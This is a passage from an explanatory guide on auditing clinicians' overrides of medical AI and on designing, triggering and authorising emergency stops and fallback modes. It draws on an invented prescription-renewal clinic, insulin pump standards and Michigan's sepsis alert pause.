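- In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, AI output differed from the radiology report in 546 of 650 scans. The radiologist who adjudicated sided with the report in all but two.

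*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study in routine care, measured only whether doctors accepted the software's suggestions. The software, used in a Taiwanese hospital, flags prescriptions that lack a matching diagnosis. Doctors accepted its suggestions for 57% of 10,006 flagged prescriptions. Acceptance fell from 72% to 51% over the year. The fall could reflect growing distrust, but the number of doctors using the software also rose from 17 to 44, and the later users may have been less inclined to accept suggestions from the start. Nobody judged whether the rejections were right, so the figures can't show whether the software or the doctors needed to improve.

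Even experts can't always tell whether an override was right. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to classify 50 knee X-rays with and without AI. Measured against the public dataset's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then re-read the images and found that 23 of the 50 had no clear answer. On the remaining 27, the gain was smaller (78.4% to 80.8%) and could have been due to chance. The students weren't clinicians, but a hospital could make the same mistake by requiring its auditors to call every override right or wrong.

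### A monthly review of the log

Each month, the hypothetical clinic could break down its override rate, audit a sample of cases, plot the trend and report confirmed errors to the software company.

Override rates are more useful when broken down by reviewer, site, patient group, software version and reason, because an overall rate can hide large differences. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 gene-based alerts about painkillers, but the rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before and only 4% of the rest. A rheumatology clinic probably sees many long-standing users, so its higher rate doesn't necessarily mean its doctors were more careless.

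Comparing reviewers by their override rates requires the same caution. Cho and colleagues compared the most frequent overriders, who overrode 95% of their kidney alerts, with others who overrode 79%. Experts judged 28% of the frequent overriders' overrides appropriate, only slightly below the 32% for the others. A rate very close to zero is more suspicious. A doctor at the invented clinic who reviews 300 renewals in a day would normally override six or seven, and a day with none would happen by chance about once in 700 days. Because the clinic promised staff that routine reports would show only team figures, the analyst could replace names with codes and send each doctor their own figures privately.

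An AI can fail some patient groups while its overall figures stay good, so each group needs a separate look. In the worked example in *The EU AI Act*, a hospital learns that its cancer software may perform worse for patients of Asian or African descent. It tells clinicians to scrutinise those cases more closely and logs overrides to find signs of bias. The extra scrutiny is sensible for the patients, but it could raise the override rate in those groups even if the software worked equally well for them. The hospital would have to audit accepted cases from every group to tell whether a higher rate came from bias or from the extra scrutiny.

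The reasons and timing in override records can point to faults outside the AI. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about unverified home medicines that appeared when physicians started the task before pharmacists had finished their part, a problem that retraining a model wouldn't fix.

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reviewing a random sample of agreements as well as disagreements, and hiding the verdict under review from the auditors. The clinic could mix 100 overrides with 500 accepted renewals, show the auditor only what was known at the time, and ask for "renew", "change", "refuse" or "no clear answer". Hiding the outcome also matters, because a reasonable decision looks worse once the auditor knows the patient ended up in hospital.

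The clinic should write down its criteria before reviewing doctors' responses. The Seoul reviewers often disagreed about whether a response was appropriate, with a kappa of 0.28 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Cho and colleagues had six clinicians revise their criteria until they agreed on over 90% of 50 trial cases, and their reviewers then reached a kappa of 0.93.

Together, the two samples give an estimate of the catch rate in live work. In a month of 20 working days, the clinic would log about 436 overrides among 20,000 renewals. If 55% of the sampled overrides were right, doctors caught about 240 errors. If 4 of the 500 sampled acceptances were wrong, they missed about 157. The catch rate is:

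240 / (240 + 157) ≈ 60%

The 95% interval is wide, from 38% to 80%, even if the clinic treats the number of caught errors as exact. Three months of similar results would narrow it to about 47% to 73%. At six minutes per case, the audit takes 60 hours a month, about a tenth of the time doctors spend on approval.

A clinic that expects 22 overrides a day and charts them with limits of three standard deviations would investigate any day with fewer than 8 or more than 35. These limits are too wide to catch much. If a laboratory fault doubled the software's errors, the doctors would make about 34 overrides a day, and most days would still fall within the limits. A weekly chart is more sensitive. It would expect 109 overrides, with limits of about 78 and 140, and the same fault would produce 168, well above the upper limit.

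Fading attention is harder to spot. If the doctors started catching 30% of errors instead of 60%, the weekly count would fall to about 79, just inside the lower limit. If the software developed a new kind of error that the doctors never noticed, the chart wouldn't change. Clinicians' trust in a model can also hide its decline when a hospital judges the model by patients' outcomes. In a simulation in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), clinicians who followed the model too closely substantially delayed the alarm in one scenario but made little difference in another.

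The AI's provider needs the confirmed errors, including the ones doctors accepted, and the number of cases audited. A finding such as "Eleven of this month's 14 confirmed errors involved a kidney test more than a year old" is far more useful than an override rate. *The EU AI Act* gives an example of a contract that requires the provider to explain the root cause of any high-priority incident within 48 hours. For ordinary errors, the clinic could ask for a slower written reply, then check the next version's log to see whether the fix worked. The clinic's doctors should also see the errors they missed.

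### Retraining on overrides

If a company trained its AI on overrides, treating each one as an expert's correction of a mistake, many of the labels could be wrong. At the hypothetical clinic, 10 of each day's 22 corrections would be. If the company trained on every final decision instead, the 8 AI errors that clinicians accepted would count as correct answers.

The damage would be worst where doctors tend to miss the same problems. In the clinic's test with planted errors, doctors missed 17 of 25 renewals for patients with overdue kidney tests. A model trained on decisions like those would learn that such renewals are usually fine. It might then stop flagging them, and the override rate would fall.

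Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, want to train AI on overrides but recognise several of these dangers. Suppose the AI correctly recommends a heart-failure drug, and 35 of 50 primary-care clinicians override it because they have never started a patient on that drug. A simple learning system would treat the recommendation as bad and stop making it. Singh and colleagues call this "suppression bias". Once the recommendation disappears, clinicians can no longer accept or override it, so the system gets no evidence that it was right.

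Their remedy is to give more weight to clinicians who are better at the task. Each clinician has an estimated capability κ between 0 and 1 for a type of decision, and their choices count with weight:

β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

Here β₀ is the weight that everyone gets and β₁ is the extra weight for skill. Estimating κ is difficult because the system scores clinicians partly by how well its current model predicts their choices, so a doctor who is right when the model is wrong may look incapable. Singh and colleagues propose checking the trained model against patients' outcomes but have not yet reported results. They warn that experienced clinicians may share a bias, which the weighting would then amplify.

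Research on related problems gives reasons to be careful:

- Clinical experts who saw a model's suggestions corrected some of its errors but took less initiative themselves, according to *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021). It warns of a feedback loop if their labels go back into the model.
- Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, explain that clinicians who follow an imperfect model change the data from which later versions learn.
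- Pooling many people's answers doesn't remove a bias they share. In a field experiment on labelling medical images, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that biases about rare events carried over into the pooled labels. Statistical correction of those labels improved the models trained on them.

A company that wants to learn from the clinic's log should therefore train on cases that auditors have adjudicated, including randomly chosen acceptances. Before release, it should compare the new version with the old one on cases not used in development, as Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend for any change driven by an AI grader's scores. The clinic can reserve some of its audited cases for this comparison and never send them to the company.

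### Targets for the override rate

Managers who see an override rate on a dashboard may be tempted to set a target for it. The model hospital in *The EU AI Act* sends its board such a dashboard every quarter, which is reasonable as long as nobody's appraisal depends on the override rate.

Suppose the invented clinic decides that 22 overrides a day is too many and asks doctors for no more than 11. Doctors can comply by challenging fewer proposals. If they caught half as many errors and made half as many false changes, overrides would fall to 11, which the dashboard would show as a 50% improvement, but wrong final actions would rise from about 18 to 19.

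A minimum override rate, perhaps to prove that doctors are paying attention, could do much more harm. If the clinic required 50 overrides a day and doctors reached that number by changing renewals at random, nearly all of the 28 extra changes would make correct proposals wrong. About 46 final actions would be wrong, more than twice as many as with no review at all. Doctors might instead make harmless edits and log them as overrides, which would protect patients but ruin the data.

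Managers can also change the override rate without affecting anyone's judgment. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a hospital's system intercepted 97% of the prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts, 54% of those that triggered warnings and 1% of those that triggered reminders. The alerts concerned different problems, so the alert level doesn't explain the whole gap, but a hospital under pressure to reduce overrides could make its alerts harder to dismiss.

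If the clinic wants targets, it could set them for the review, such as auditing all 600 sampled cases by the end of the month and sending confirmed errors to the company within five working days. Doctors can't meet either target by approving more renewals.

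## Designing an emergency stop that leaves patients safe

If an automated insulin pump loses power, its software can no longer give a wrong dose, but the wearer gets no insulin, which is dangerous. A pump in a safe state keeps delivering a known background dose or, if it can't, sounds an alarm so that the wearer knows to inject.

Other systems leave less obvious dangers behind when they stop. A triage tool for chest X-rays may have moved hundreds of scans down or out of the queue, and if it halts without putting them back, radiologists may not realise that the scans are unread. A prescribing agent may have sent orders that pharmacies will keep filling. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act leaves providers to define a safe halt.

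The standard for a safe state is ordinary care without the AI, but the AI may have replaced that care. If the invented clinic's receptionist stopped taking renewal calls two years ago, staff may no longer remember how to handle them, and the clinic has to rebuild that process before relying on it.

### Stopping the renewal service at noon

A hospital or clinic can design a stop in seven steps, ideally before the system goes live:

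1. List everything the system controls.
2. Define a safe state for each function.
3. Name the fallback and work out how many cases it can handle.
4. Decide what happens to actions in progress.
5. Reverse what can still be reversed.
6. Tell staff and patients.
7. Preserve the logs.

Suppose the renewal service runs from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. and receives 100 requests an hour. A pharmacist has questioned several odd renewals, the earliest sent just after 11 a.m. Nobody knows the cause, and at noon the clinic stops the service with 40 requests in the queue.

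The list of what the service controls should come from its permissions, because a sales brochure may omit some functions. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic hospitals, warns that many commercial tools request broad access to health records to simplify installation. At the clinic, the permissions might show that the service also texts patients, books blood tests and removes requests from the receptionist's task list once it starts work on them. That last function is easy to overlook, and it would hide the 40 waiting requests from staff.

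Each function needs its own safe state. The safe state for renewals is that no new prescription goes out and every open request returns to the task list. Texts that say "your tablets are on their way" have to stop too, but reminders about blood tests could continue if they don't depend on the faulty part. The function that tracks who is about to run out of tablets should keep running, since staff need it most during a stop.

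The fallback is a doctor who writes renewals by hand. If a simple one takes two minutes, the doctor can handle 30 an hour. The number of requests waiting after t hours is:

q + (a − m)t

Suppose 40 patients are waiting at the moment of the stop, 100 more arrive each hour, and staff can handle 30 each hour. By six o'clock, six hours after the stop, 40 + (100 − 30) × 6 = 460 patients would be waiting.

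Most of the 640 requests can wait, as long as the doctor knows which ones can't. If a fifth of the patients will run out of tablets before the next working day, one doctor would need a little over four hours to handle their 128 requests. But the fallback can't last long. Even with two doctors each working ten hours a day, the clinic could handle only 600 of each day's 1,000 requests, so the backlog would grow by 400 a day.

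The service had already sent the pharmacy about 90 prescriptions without a doctor's approval between eleven and noon. Patients usually collect their tablets about two hours after a renewal, so most of the 90 should still be at the pharmacy. Asking the pharmacy to hold them while a doctor checks each one is a better first step than cancelling them all, because most are probably right and cancelling those would leave patients without tablets. At two minutes each, the checks take three hours. Together with the urgent requests, they come to more than seven hours of work in a six-hour afternoon, so the clinic's plan has to name a second doctor.

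The clinic then has to reverse any renewal that proves wrong. The American standard for electronic prescriptions includes a cancellation message, CancelRx, and the pharmacy's reply shows whether the cancellation worked. If the pharmacy refuses or doesn't reply, the clinic should assume the prescription is still active and phone the pharmacy. If the fault had begun at nine, the service would have sent about 270 doubtful renewals, and patients would already have collected about 90 of them. Cancelling can't undo those, so someone would have to phone the patients.

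Staff need to know what has stopped, when it stopped, which cases are in doubt and what to do with the next request. Waiting patients need to know when to expect an answer and whom to call if they are nearly out of tablets. An automatic reply that still promises a renewal within the hour would do harm, because patients would wait instead of phoning.

Restarting a program often clears its working memory, so the service should save its queue, settings and recent inputs as it stops, if this doesn't delay the halt. The logger should run separately so it can still record cancellations and phone calls after the rest of the service is off.

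### How far a stop should reach

The clinic stopped everything at noon because it didn't know the cause. With more information, it could have chosen something narrower.

| Scope | Example at the invented clinic | When it makes sense | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One action | Block one renewal | The case looks like an isolated error | The same error affects other patients |
| One patient | Send all of one patient's requests to a doctor | The patient's record is wrong or unusual | Nobody remembers to lift the block |
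| One function | Stop renewals but keep blood-test reminders | The fault is confined to one task | Both functions use the same faulty data |
| One site | Stop the service at one branch | The cause is local, such as a laboratory or a scanner | Other sites have the same problem |
| One software version | Return to last month's version | Errors began after an update | The old version can't read newer data |
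| All users | Halt the service at every clinic | The cause is unknown and the possible harm is serious | Every clinic needs its fallback at once |

Blocking one action is an override, but stops of any other scope need technical preparation. A clinic can go back to last month's version only if the company has kept it ready to run, and it can stop the system at one branch only if the software treats branches separately. The clinic should therefore ask which scopes the product supports before buying it.

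A stop that is too narrow leaves some patients exposed to the fault, and one that is too wide can overwhelm the fallback. If the cause is unknown and requests can wait a few hours, it is usually better to start wide and narrow the stop later. Suppose the clinic discovers at two o'clock that one laboratory changed the units of its kidney test. About 150 renewals a day depend on that laboratory. The clinic can restart the service for everyone else and keep those patients' renewals with a doctor.

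It could also return those 150 cases to approval before action. This partial stop corresponds to what Liu and Liu call downgrading an action. At six minutes each, the approvals would take 15 hours of doctors' time a day, and the other 850 patients would notice no difference.

If a system is badly broken, requiring doctors to approve each action again isn't enough. Suppose a fault raises the service's error rate from 2% to 10%, and doctors have to approve all 1,000 renewals. With the original catch rate of 60%, they would miss 40 of the 100 errors and wrongly change about 9 correct renewals. That leaves about 49 wrong actions, compared with 20 when the service works normally and nobody checks it. The catch rate could also be lower for a kind of error the doctors have never seen. If the proposals are unreliable, the screen should hide them and let the doctor decide from the patient's record.

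### How closed-loop medical devices fall back

The most developed precedent is the physiologic closed-loop device, which measures something in the patient's body and adjusts treatment automatically. Some ventilators, anaesthetic machines and insulin pumps work this way. Their makers have had to plan for failure because a patient may depend on the treatment from minute to minute.

The international standard for them is IEC 60601-1-10, part of the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020). The commission first published it in 2007, and it covers many kinds of controller, including neural networks. It applies only to devices that use feedback measured from the patient, so X-ray triage and the invented renewal service fall outside it. But both can use its concept of a fallback mode, which a device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic operation.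 The standard includes fallback modes in the device's specifications, so the manufacturer has to consider failure while designing the device.

The US FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) builds on the same clause. This guidance isn't binding and makes no specific recommendations about machine learning, but it describes a good fallback in some detail. In one example, a sensor disconnects from a device that is delivering a drug. The device alerts the user and keeps delivering the drug at a preset level, without feedback. The screen should show why the mode changed, how to fix the problem, how much of the drug the patient has received and how their vital signs have changed over time.

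The history matters because automation can hide a patient's decline. Suppose a patient needs more and more of a drug that supports blood pressure, and a device keeps raising the dose. The pressure stays normal and no alarm sounds. If the device then stops, a nurse who looks only at the current pressure will think the patient is stable.

The FDA also recommends that nothing impede a user who needs to take over treatment. Manufacturers should consider how fast users can react, whether users can reach the controls and what training they need, and then verify that users can do what the fallback requires. Before automatic treatment resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Otherwise it might add a full dose to one that a nurse has just given.

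A fallback mode helps only with faults that the device detects. In AESIA's example of corrupted blood readings, the wrong numbers might look plausible, and the pump would carry on as normal. As a partial remedy, the FDA's guidance suggests warning the user when the device has been delivering at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching its target. That would reveal some false readings, but a person still needs a way to switch off the automation when the device detects no fault.

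For automated insulin dosing, the US FDA has issued two rules containing "special controls", which apply to a particular type of device and, unlike guidance, are binding. *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) covers pumps that take commands from separate dosing software, and *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) covers the software. Both rules require treatment to remain safe when the connection between devices is interrupted, lost or restored. The pump rule gives the example of a pump that reverts to a safe, pre-programmed rate.

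Placing this duty on both sides makes sense because neither device can send commands to the other once the connection is down. The pump has to detect the lost connection and respond on its own. Restoring a connection can be dangerous too. If the invented service lost its link to the pharmacy for an hour and then sent all its stored renewals, some patients would receive a second prescription for tablets that a doctor had already ordered by hand. The service should check each stored renewal against the patient's current record before sending it.

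Both rules also require a record of commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, and the pump must record all drug delivery too. An investigator can use these entries to tell whether the software never sent a stop command or the pump never received it.

### What one insulin system does

The Omnipod 5 is an insulin pump that sticks to the skin. A separate sensor measures glucose, and the dosing algorithm runs on the pump itself, according to the FDA (2025). The pump can therefore calculate doses without a phone or a company's server.

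If the pump receives no sensor readings for 20 minutes, it enters a mode called "Automated: Limited", according to Innolitics, a consultancy with an online collection of device clearances. In this mode, the pump delivers no more than the pre-programmed basal insulin, the steady background dose. The same limit applies while a new sensor warms up. Full automation resumes when a valid reading arrives, without any action by the wearer.

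The 20-minute wait is a compromise. A shorter wait would trigger the fallback every time the wearer rolled over in bed and briefly blocked the signal, and a longer one would leave the algorithm working with old readings. The limit on insulin protects against dangerously low blood sugar while the pump has no glucose readings, but it also prevents the pump from correcting high blood sugar after a meal, so the wearer has to test their blood and decide on a dose.

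If the wearer switches automation off, the system enters Manual Mode, which disables the AI algorithm. The pump keeps delivering insulin at the rates in the wearer's programme. This single action puts the wearer on a form of treatment that people with diabetes managed with for decades before automated dosing existed.

The MiniMed 780G, a rival pump, handles a longer loss of data differently. It can deliver basal insulin based on the wearer's past use. After four hours of this, its automated feature, SmartGuard, may stop, according to MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard™ feature*. The pump then shows what is required before automation can resume, such as a blood glucose reading. It seems sensible to resume automatically after a short gap but require a fresh check after a long one, because more may have changed.

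MiniMed's pump also shows how a fallback can go out of date. The basal setting for manual mode has no effect while SmartGuard is running, so a wearer may not look at it for a year. If they have lost weight in that time, the old setting could give them too much insulin when automation stops. MiniMed has added a message that appears when the manual setting would deliver more insulin than the wearer typically needs. Hospital phone lists and paper forms also go out of date, so somebody should check them on a fixed date.

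### Safe states for five systems

When the AI in an insulin pump stops, the same device can fall back on a simple, well-understood treatment. Many other medical AI systems lack this built-in fallback and usually depend on people to take over, so those people have to know that the AI has stopped.

| System | Safe state | Fallback | Usual scope of a stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insulin pump | A known basal dose continues, or an alarm sounds if the pump can't deliver it | The wearer tests their blood and doses by hand, with a spare pen or syringe | One patient, or one software version |
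| Chest X-ray triage | Every unread X-ray is in the radiologists' queue, including those the tool set aside | Radiologists read by clinical urgency, then by time of arrival | One site |
| Sepsis alert | Screens show that alerts are off, and no old risk scores remain | Nurses check vital signs on a schedule and use a simple scoring chart | One site |
| AI-drafted messages | Patients' messages are in the clinicians' inbox with no drafts attached | Clinicians write their own replies, urgent ones first | One function, or one software version |
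| Prescription renewal (invented) | No new renewals go out, and staff have lists of open requests and doubtful prescriptions | Doctors handle patients who are about to run out | One function, or patients of one laboratory |

Stopping an X-ray triage tool may add only a modest amount of work. At the rate in Plesner and colleagues' Danish study, radiologists at a hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day would have to read about 17 more each day. X-rays that the tool cleared before the stop are a harder problem. If the hospital stopped the tool because it was missing disease, radiologists should also read the X-rays it had cleared since the last date on which someone confirmed that it was working.

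When a sepsis alert system stops, nurses who have relied on it for years may take the absence of alerts to mean that no patient seems to be at risk, which is dangerous. Every screen where an alert could have appeared has to show a notice that the system is off, and the hospital has to schedule sepsis checks that take place whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends a stop control for drafted messages, which a clinician reads before they go out, but treats it as essential only for riskier actions, such as placing orders or changing a medication list. That ranking is reasonable, but doctors missed so many errors in Biro and colleagues' simulation that a batch of faulty drafts should be removed from the inbox, not left for clinicians to catch.

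### When the stop itself fails

A stop control can also fail, and it is most likely to fail when other systems are failing. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and many general practices in England lost access to their appointment and records system. If the invented clinic's stop button is on a web page hosted by the software company, an outage like this could disable the page while the service keeps running elsewhere.

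The clinic therefore needs a second way, independent of the company, to stop the service. One option is to withdraw the service's permission to write prescriptions. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends giving each AI agent only the access it needs, and a clinic that controls this access can also remove it. The clinic should check how quickly the removal takes effect, because some systems issue a digital pass that remains valid until it expires. If that takes an hour, the service could send another 90 renewals.

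Another option is to have the service stop unless it regularly receives a signal to continue. A small program at the clinic would send the signal every minute, and the connection to the pharmacy would close if none arrived within a set time. A ten-minute limit could let up to 15 unapproved renewals go out after contact was lost. A one-minute limit would reduce that to one or two, but a brief network fault would halt the service. This design suits renewals, which can wait, but would be wrong for an insulin pump, which has to keep delivering insulin when it loses contact.

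An outage can also disable the fallback. If the health-record system is down, a doctor can't see the list of waiting patients, even if the stop worked. Every hour, the clinic could save the list to a computer that works offline, including each patient's phone number, current drugs and remaining tablets.

Old outputs can remain on screen after a system has stopped. A patient's sepsis score from 11:58 might still read "low risk" at 16:00, when the patient could be very ill. Each score should carry its own expiry time, so that the screen removes it even if no stop command arrives. The screen should then show "no current score", because staff might read a blank space or a zero as reassurance. An X-ray list may also stay in the order the AI chose, which is harder to notice, so the stop has to sort it again.

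Connected systems may also keep running after a stop. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes a chain in which a diagnostic agent passes a recommendation to a scheduling agent, which triggers a third agent to ask an insurer for approval. Each treats what it receives as authoritative, so stopping the first does not correct errors it has already passed on. The guide also warns that a pause may not reach every component. The stop should therefore go to each connected system separately, and each should confirm that it has halted. If the invented service is connected to five systems and four confirm, staff should assume that the fifth is still running and disconnect it. Work in the chain should also be labelled with the software version that produced it, so that the other systems can set it aside.

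People will sometimes press the button by accident. A confirmation screen prevents most of these mistakes if it states the consequence, for example "This will send 40 open requests to reception". Confirming should take only a couple of seconds and shouldn't require a password, because staff who have forgotten it couldn't stop the system in an emergency. The clinic can also limit the effect of an accidental press by having the service hold new requests for five minutes before sending them to staff. This gives the person who pressed the button time to report the mistake, and only about eight requests are delayed. A hospital shouldn't use this delay for sepsis alerts, because staff need to start their own checks immediately.

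The last failure is that nobody who can use the control is available. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* mentions fallback plans that rely on a role that is understaffed at night and at weekends. Hospitals can partly address this by giving the control to people who are always on duty, such as switchboard staff, and by letting the on-call doctor use it from home. The system can also restrict itself. If no one acknowledges a serious alarm within 15 minutes, the invented service could hold all renewals until a doctor responds. An insulin pump has to reach its safe basal dose without waiting for help, because its wearer may be asleep.

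## Deciding to stop, rehearsing it and restarting

A stop control protects nobody until someone uses it. Suppose a fault at the invented clinic raises the share of wrong renewals from 2% to 10% at eight in the morning, so that the service sends 10 wrong renewals an hour. A pharmacist notices the pattern at two in the afternoon. The clinic takes until four o'clock to agree that it should stop the service, and the halt takes another six minutes. If nobody catches a wrong renewal in the meantime, the number of patients who receive one is:

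wrong renewals per hour × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to halt)

= 10 × (6 + 2 + 0.1) = 81

About 16 of these patients would have received a wrong renewal even on a normal day, but the clinic has to trace all 81. The clinic could have reduced that number by acting faster at any step, though some steps matter far more than others.

| Change | Patients with a wrong renewal |
| --- | --- |
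| None | 81 |
| The halt takes 6 seconds instead of 6 minutes | 80 |
| The decision takes 30 minutes instead of 2 hours | 66 |
| Detection takes 1 hour instead of 6 | 31 |
| Detection takes 1 hour and the decision 30 minutes | 16 |

A faster button spares one patient, while faster detection spares fifty.

Detection can also take much longer than six hours, especially when the AI fails to issue an alert. The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses an algorithm that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and prompts their doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money, Turns Out To Require a Lot of Expensive Humans* reports that a routine check found the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse during the pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the problem, said it had failed hundreds of times to prompt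 a discussion. A doctor who receives no prompt has nothing to report, so only a routine check is likely to find the fault.

### Who may stop what

If a clinic takes two hours to decide whether to stop an AI system, the person who noticed the problem probably lacked the authority to stop it. The clinic can avoid this delay by agreeing in advance who may stop each system.

| Who | What they may stop | At the invented clinic |
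| --- | --- | --- |
| Any clinician | The AI's actions for their own patient | A pharmacist sends one patient's requests to a doctor |
| A duty lead | The system in one unit | The duty doctor halts renewals at one branch |
| A named officer | The system across the organisation | The safety lead halts the whole service |
| The provider | The product for all customers | The software company halts it at every clinic |

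A clinician's formal authority to overrule an AI may not be enough in practice. Scientific American describes a nurse named Hart, whose patient had triggered an AI sepsis alert. The charge nurse told Hart to give intravenous fluids, but Hart refused because the patient had a dialysis catheter and she feared the fluid would end up in the patient's lungs. The hospital said that it viewed AI as a tool that supports its staff's judgment and doesn't supersede it, but Hart's objection prevailed because a physician happened to overhear the argument and ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure instead.

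Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can create an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A hospital could give nurses the means with a rule that a clinician's objection suspends whatever the alert triggered until a doctor examines the patient. The examination matters because the clinician may be wrong, and an untreated patient with sepsis can deteriorate within hours.

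*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends naming the individual accountable across the whole organisation for final safety decisions about each tool, and reassigning the role when that person changes jobs. This person also needs a deputy to cover absences, since faults can occur at any time.

Because the provider has many customers, it can see problems that no single hospital would notice. But it may only be able to stop a product by sending a letter or an email, so each hospital needs an address for safety notices that someone reads every day.

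Stopping should require less authority than restarting. Halting the renewal service by mistake delays some requests, but everyone can see the delay and the clinic can switch the service back on. A mistaken restart of a faulty service exposes more patients to a danger the clinic already knew about. The first people to notice trouble are also often junior, so requiring a director's signature will delay the stop.

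Managers may worry that staff will stop the system too often and swamp the doctors who have to take over. The limits on scope reduce this risk, because a mistaken stop by one pharmacist affects one patient. The clinic should also record each stop and discuss it without blaming anyone who acted in good faith. Otherwise staff will wait until they are certain, and in the example each hour of delay affects ten more patients.

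### What should trigger a stop

Staff decide faster whether to stop a tool when they have agreed the triggers beforehand. Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to define safety thresholds, a plan for pausing the tool and a substitute way of working before it goes live. Three kinds of trigger are useful: a single severe event, a measured threshold, and the loss of a condition for safe use.

One severe event can be enough reason to stop. If the invented service sent out a weekly drug with the instruction "daily", the clinic should stop renewals of that drug at once, without waiting for a second case.

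Measured thresholds catch problems that look minor case by case. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of software that checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. If the rate at which radiologists disagree with the software rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, the department might review the affected cases and monitor the software more closely until it understands the cause. The College lets each department set its own thresholds and lists temporary suspension among the possible responses. A department could therefore set one threshold for investigating and a higher one for suspending the software.

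A clinic can stop an AI when a condition for using it no longer holds, before any patient is affected. At the invented clinic, these conditions might include a working laboratory connection, a supervisor on the rota and a software version that the clinic has tested. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography system tripled the AI's recall rate. The AI then flagged nearly half of all examinations until the site recalibrated it for the new images. If the site had suspended the AI at every upgrade until someone had tested it on the new images, it would have needed no time to detect the change, because it knew when the upgrade was due.

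### How sure to be before stopping

A threshold can be too low as well as too high. To set one, the clinic can compare the harm of waiting with the harm of a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the system is faulty, W the harm that a real fault would do while the clinic waits for confirmation, and A the harm of stopping when nothing is wrong. Stopping at once is better if:

pW > (1 − p)A

which is the same as:

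p > A / (A + W)

The harm of the stop counts only when the alarm is false, because with a real fault the clinic will have to stop anyway.

Suppose the invented clinic needs two hours to confirm a fault. The fault adds eight wrong renewals an hour to the usual two, so W is 16. A needless two-hour stop delays 200 requests and leaves one patient without tablets. If going without tablets is as bad as a wrong renewal, A is 1 and the threshold is 1/17, or about 6%. The clinic should therefore stop the service even when it is 90% sure that nothing is wrong.

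Staff can't act on "6%", so the clinic has to turn it into something they can count. Suppose a doctor checks 20 random renewals every day at noon, and experience suggests that the service has a serious fault on one day in a hundred. If k of the 20 renewals are wrong, Bayes' rule gives the odds of a fault:

(1/99) × (0.10/0.02)ᵏ × (0.90/0.98)²⁰⁻ᵏ

| Wrong renewals among 20 | Probability of a fault | What to do |
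| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2% | Carry on |
| 1 | 1% | Carry on |
| 2 | 5% | Check another 20 immediately |
| 3 | 23% | Stop |
| 4 | 62% | Stop |

On a normal day, the chance of finding three or more errors is 0.7%, so the clinic can expect about two false alarms a year. But even if the doctor spots every error, the check would find three or more on only 32% of days when the service is faulty, so the clinic also needs automatic counts and condition triggers.

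The answer changes when a false alarm does more harm. If a needless stop were as harmful as waiting, the clinic should stop only when a fault was more likely than not. This counts against advice to stop immediately in every case. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that a conference speaker named Sharma would pull a biased AI tool at once, as a hospital would pull a contaminated batch of the anaesthetic propofol. The comparison is fair when the hospital has another batch, or another way to do the AI's work.

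When a problem affects only one group of patients, stopping the software for that group may be safer than withdrawing it completely. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a hypothetical example in which software moves urgent head scans up the queue but isn't approved for children. A child with a brain haemorrhage waits several hours as a result. The department keeps the software for adults and sends every child's scan to the top of the list. Withdrawing the software completely would have slowed the diagnosis of adults without helping children any further.

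### Michigan's sepsis alert

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert made by Epic, a large supplier of health-record software. The model was sending spurious alerts because the hospital's patients now differed from those in the data used to build it, a problem that Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues call dataset shift in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They explain that the pandemic had changed who was in the hospital, and with it the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

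Nurses at one hospital were the first to notice that its sepsis model was producing too many alerts. They reported the problem to the hospital, whose clinical AI committee already had the authority to act and paused the alerts. The pause came between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first patient with COVID-19, according to Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

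Wong and colleagues later counted the alerts the model would generate, up to one per patient per day, at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
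| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Four weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

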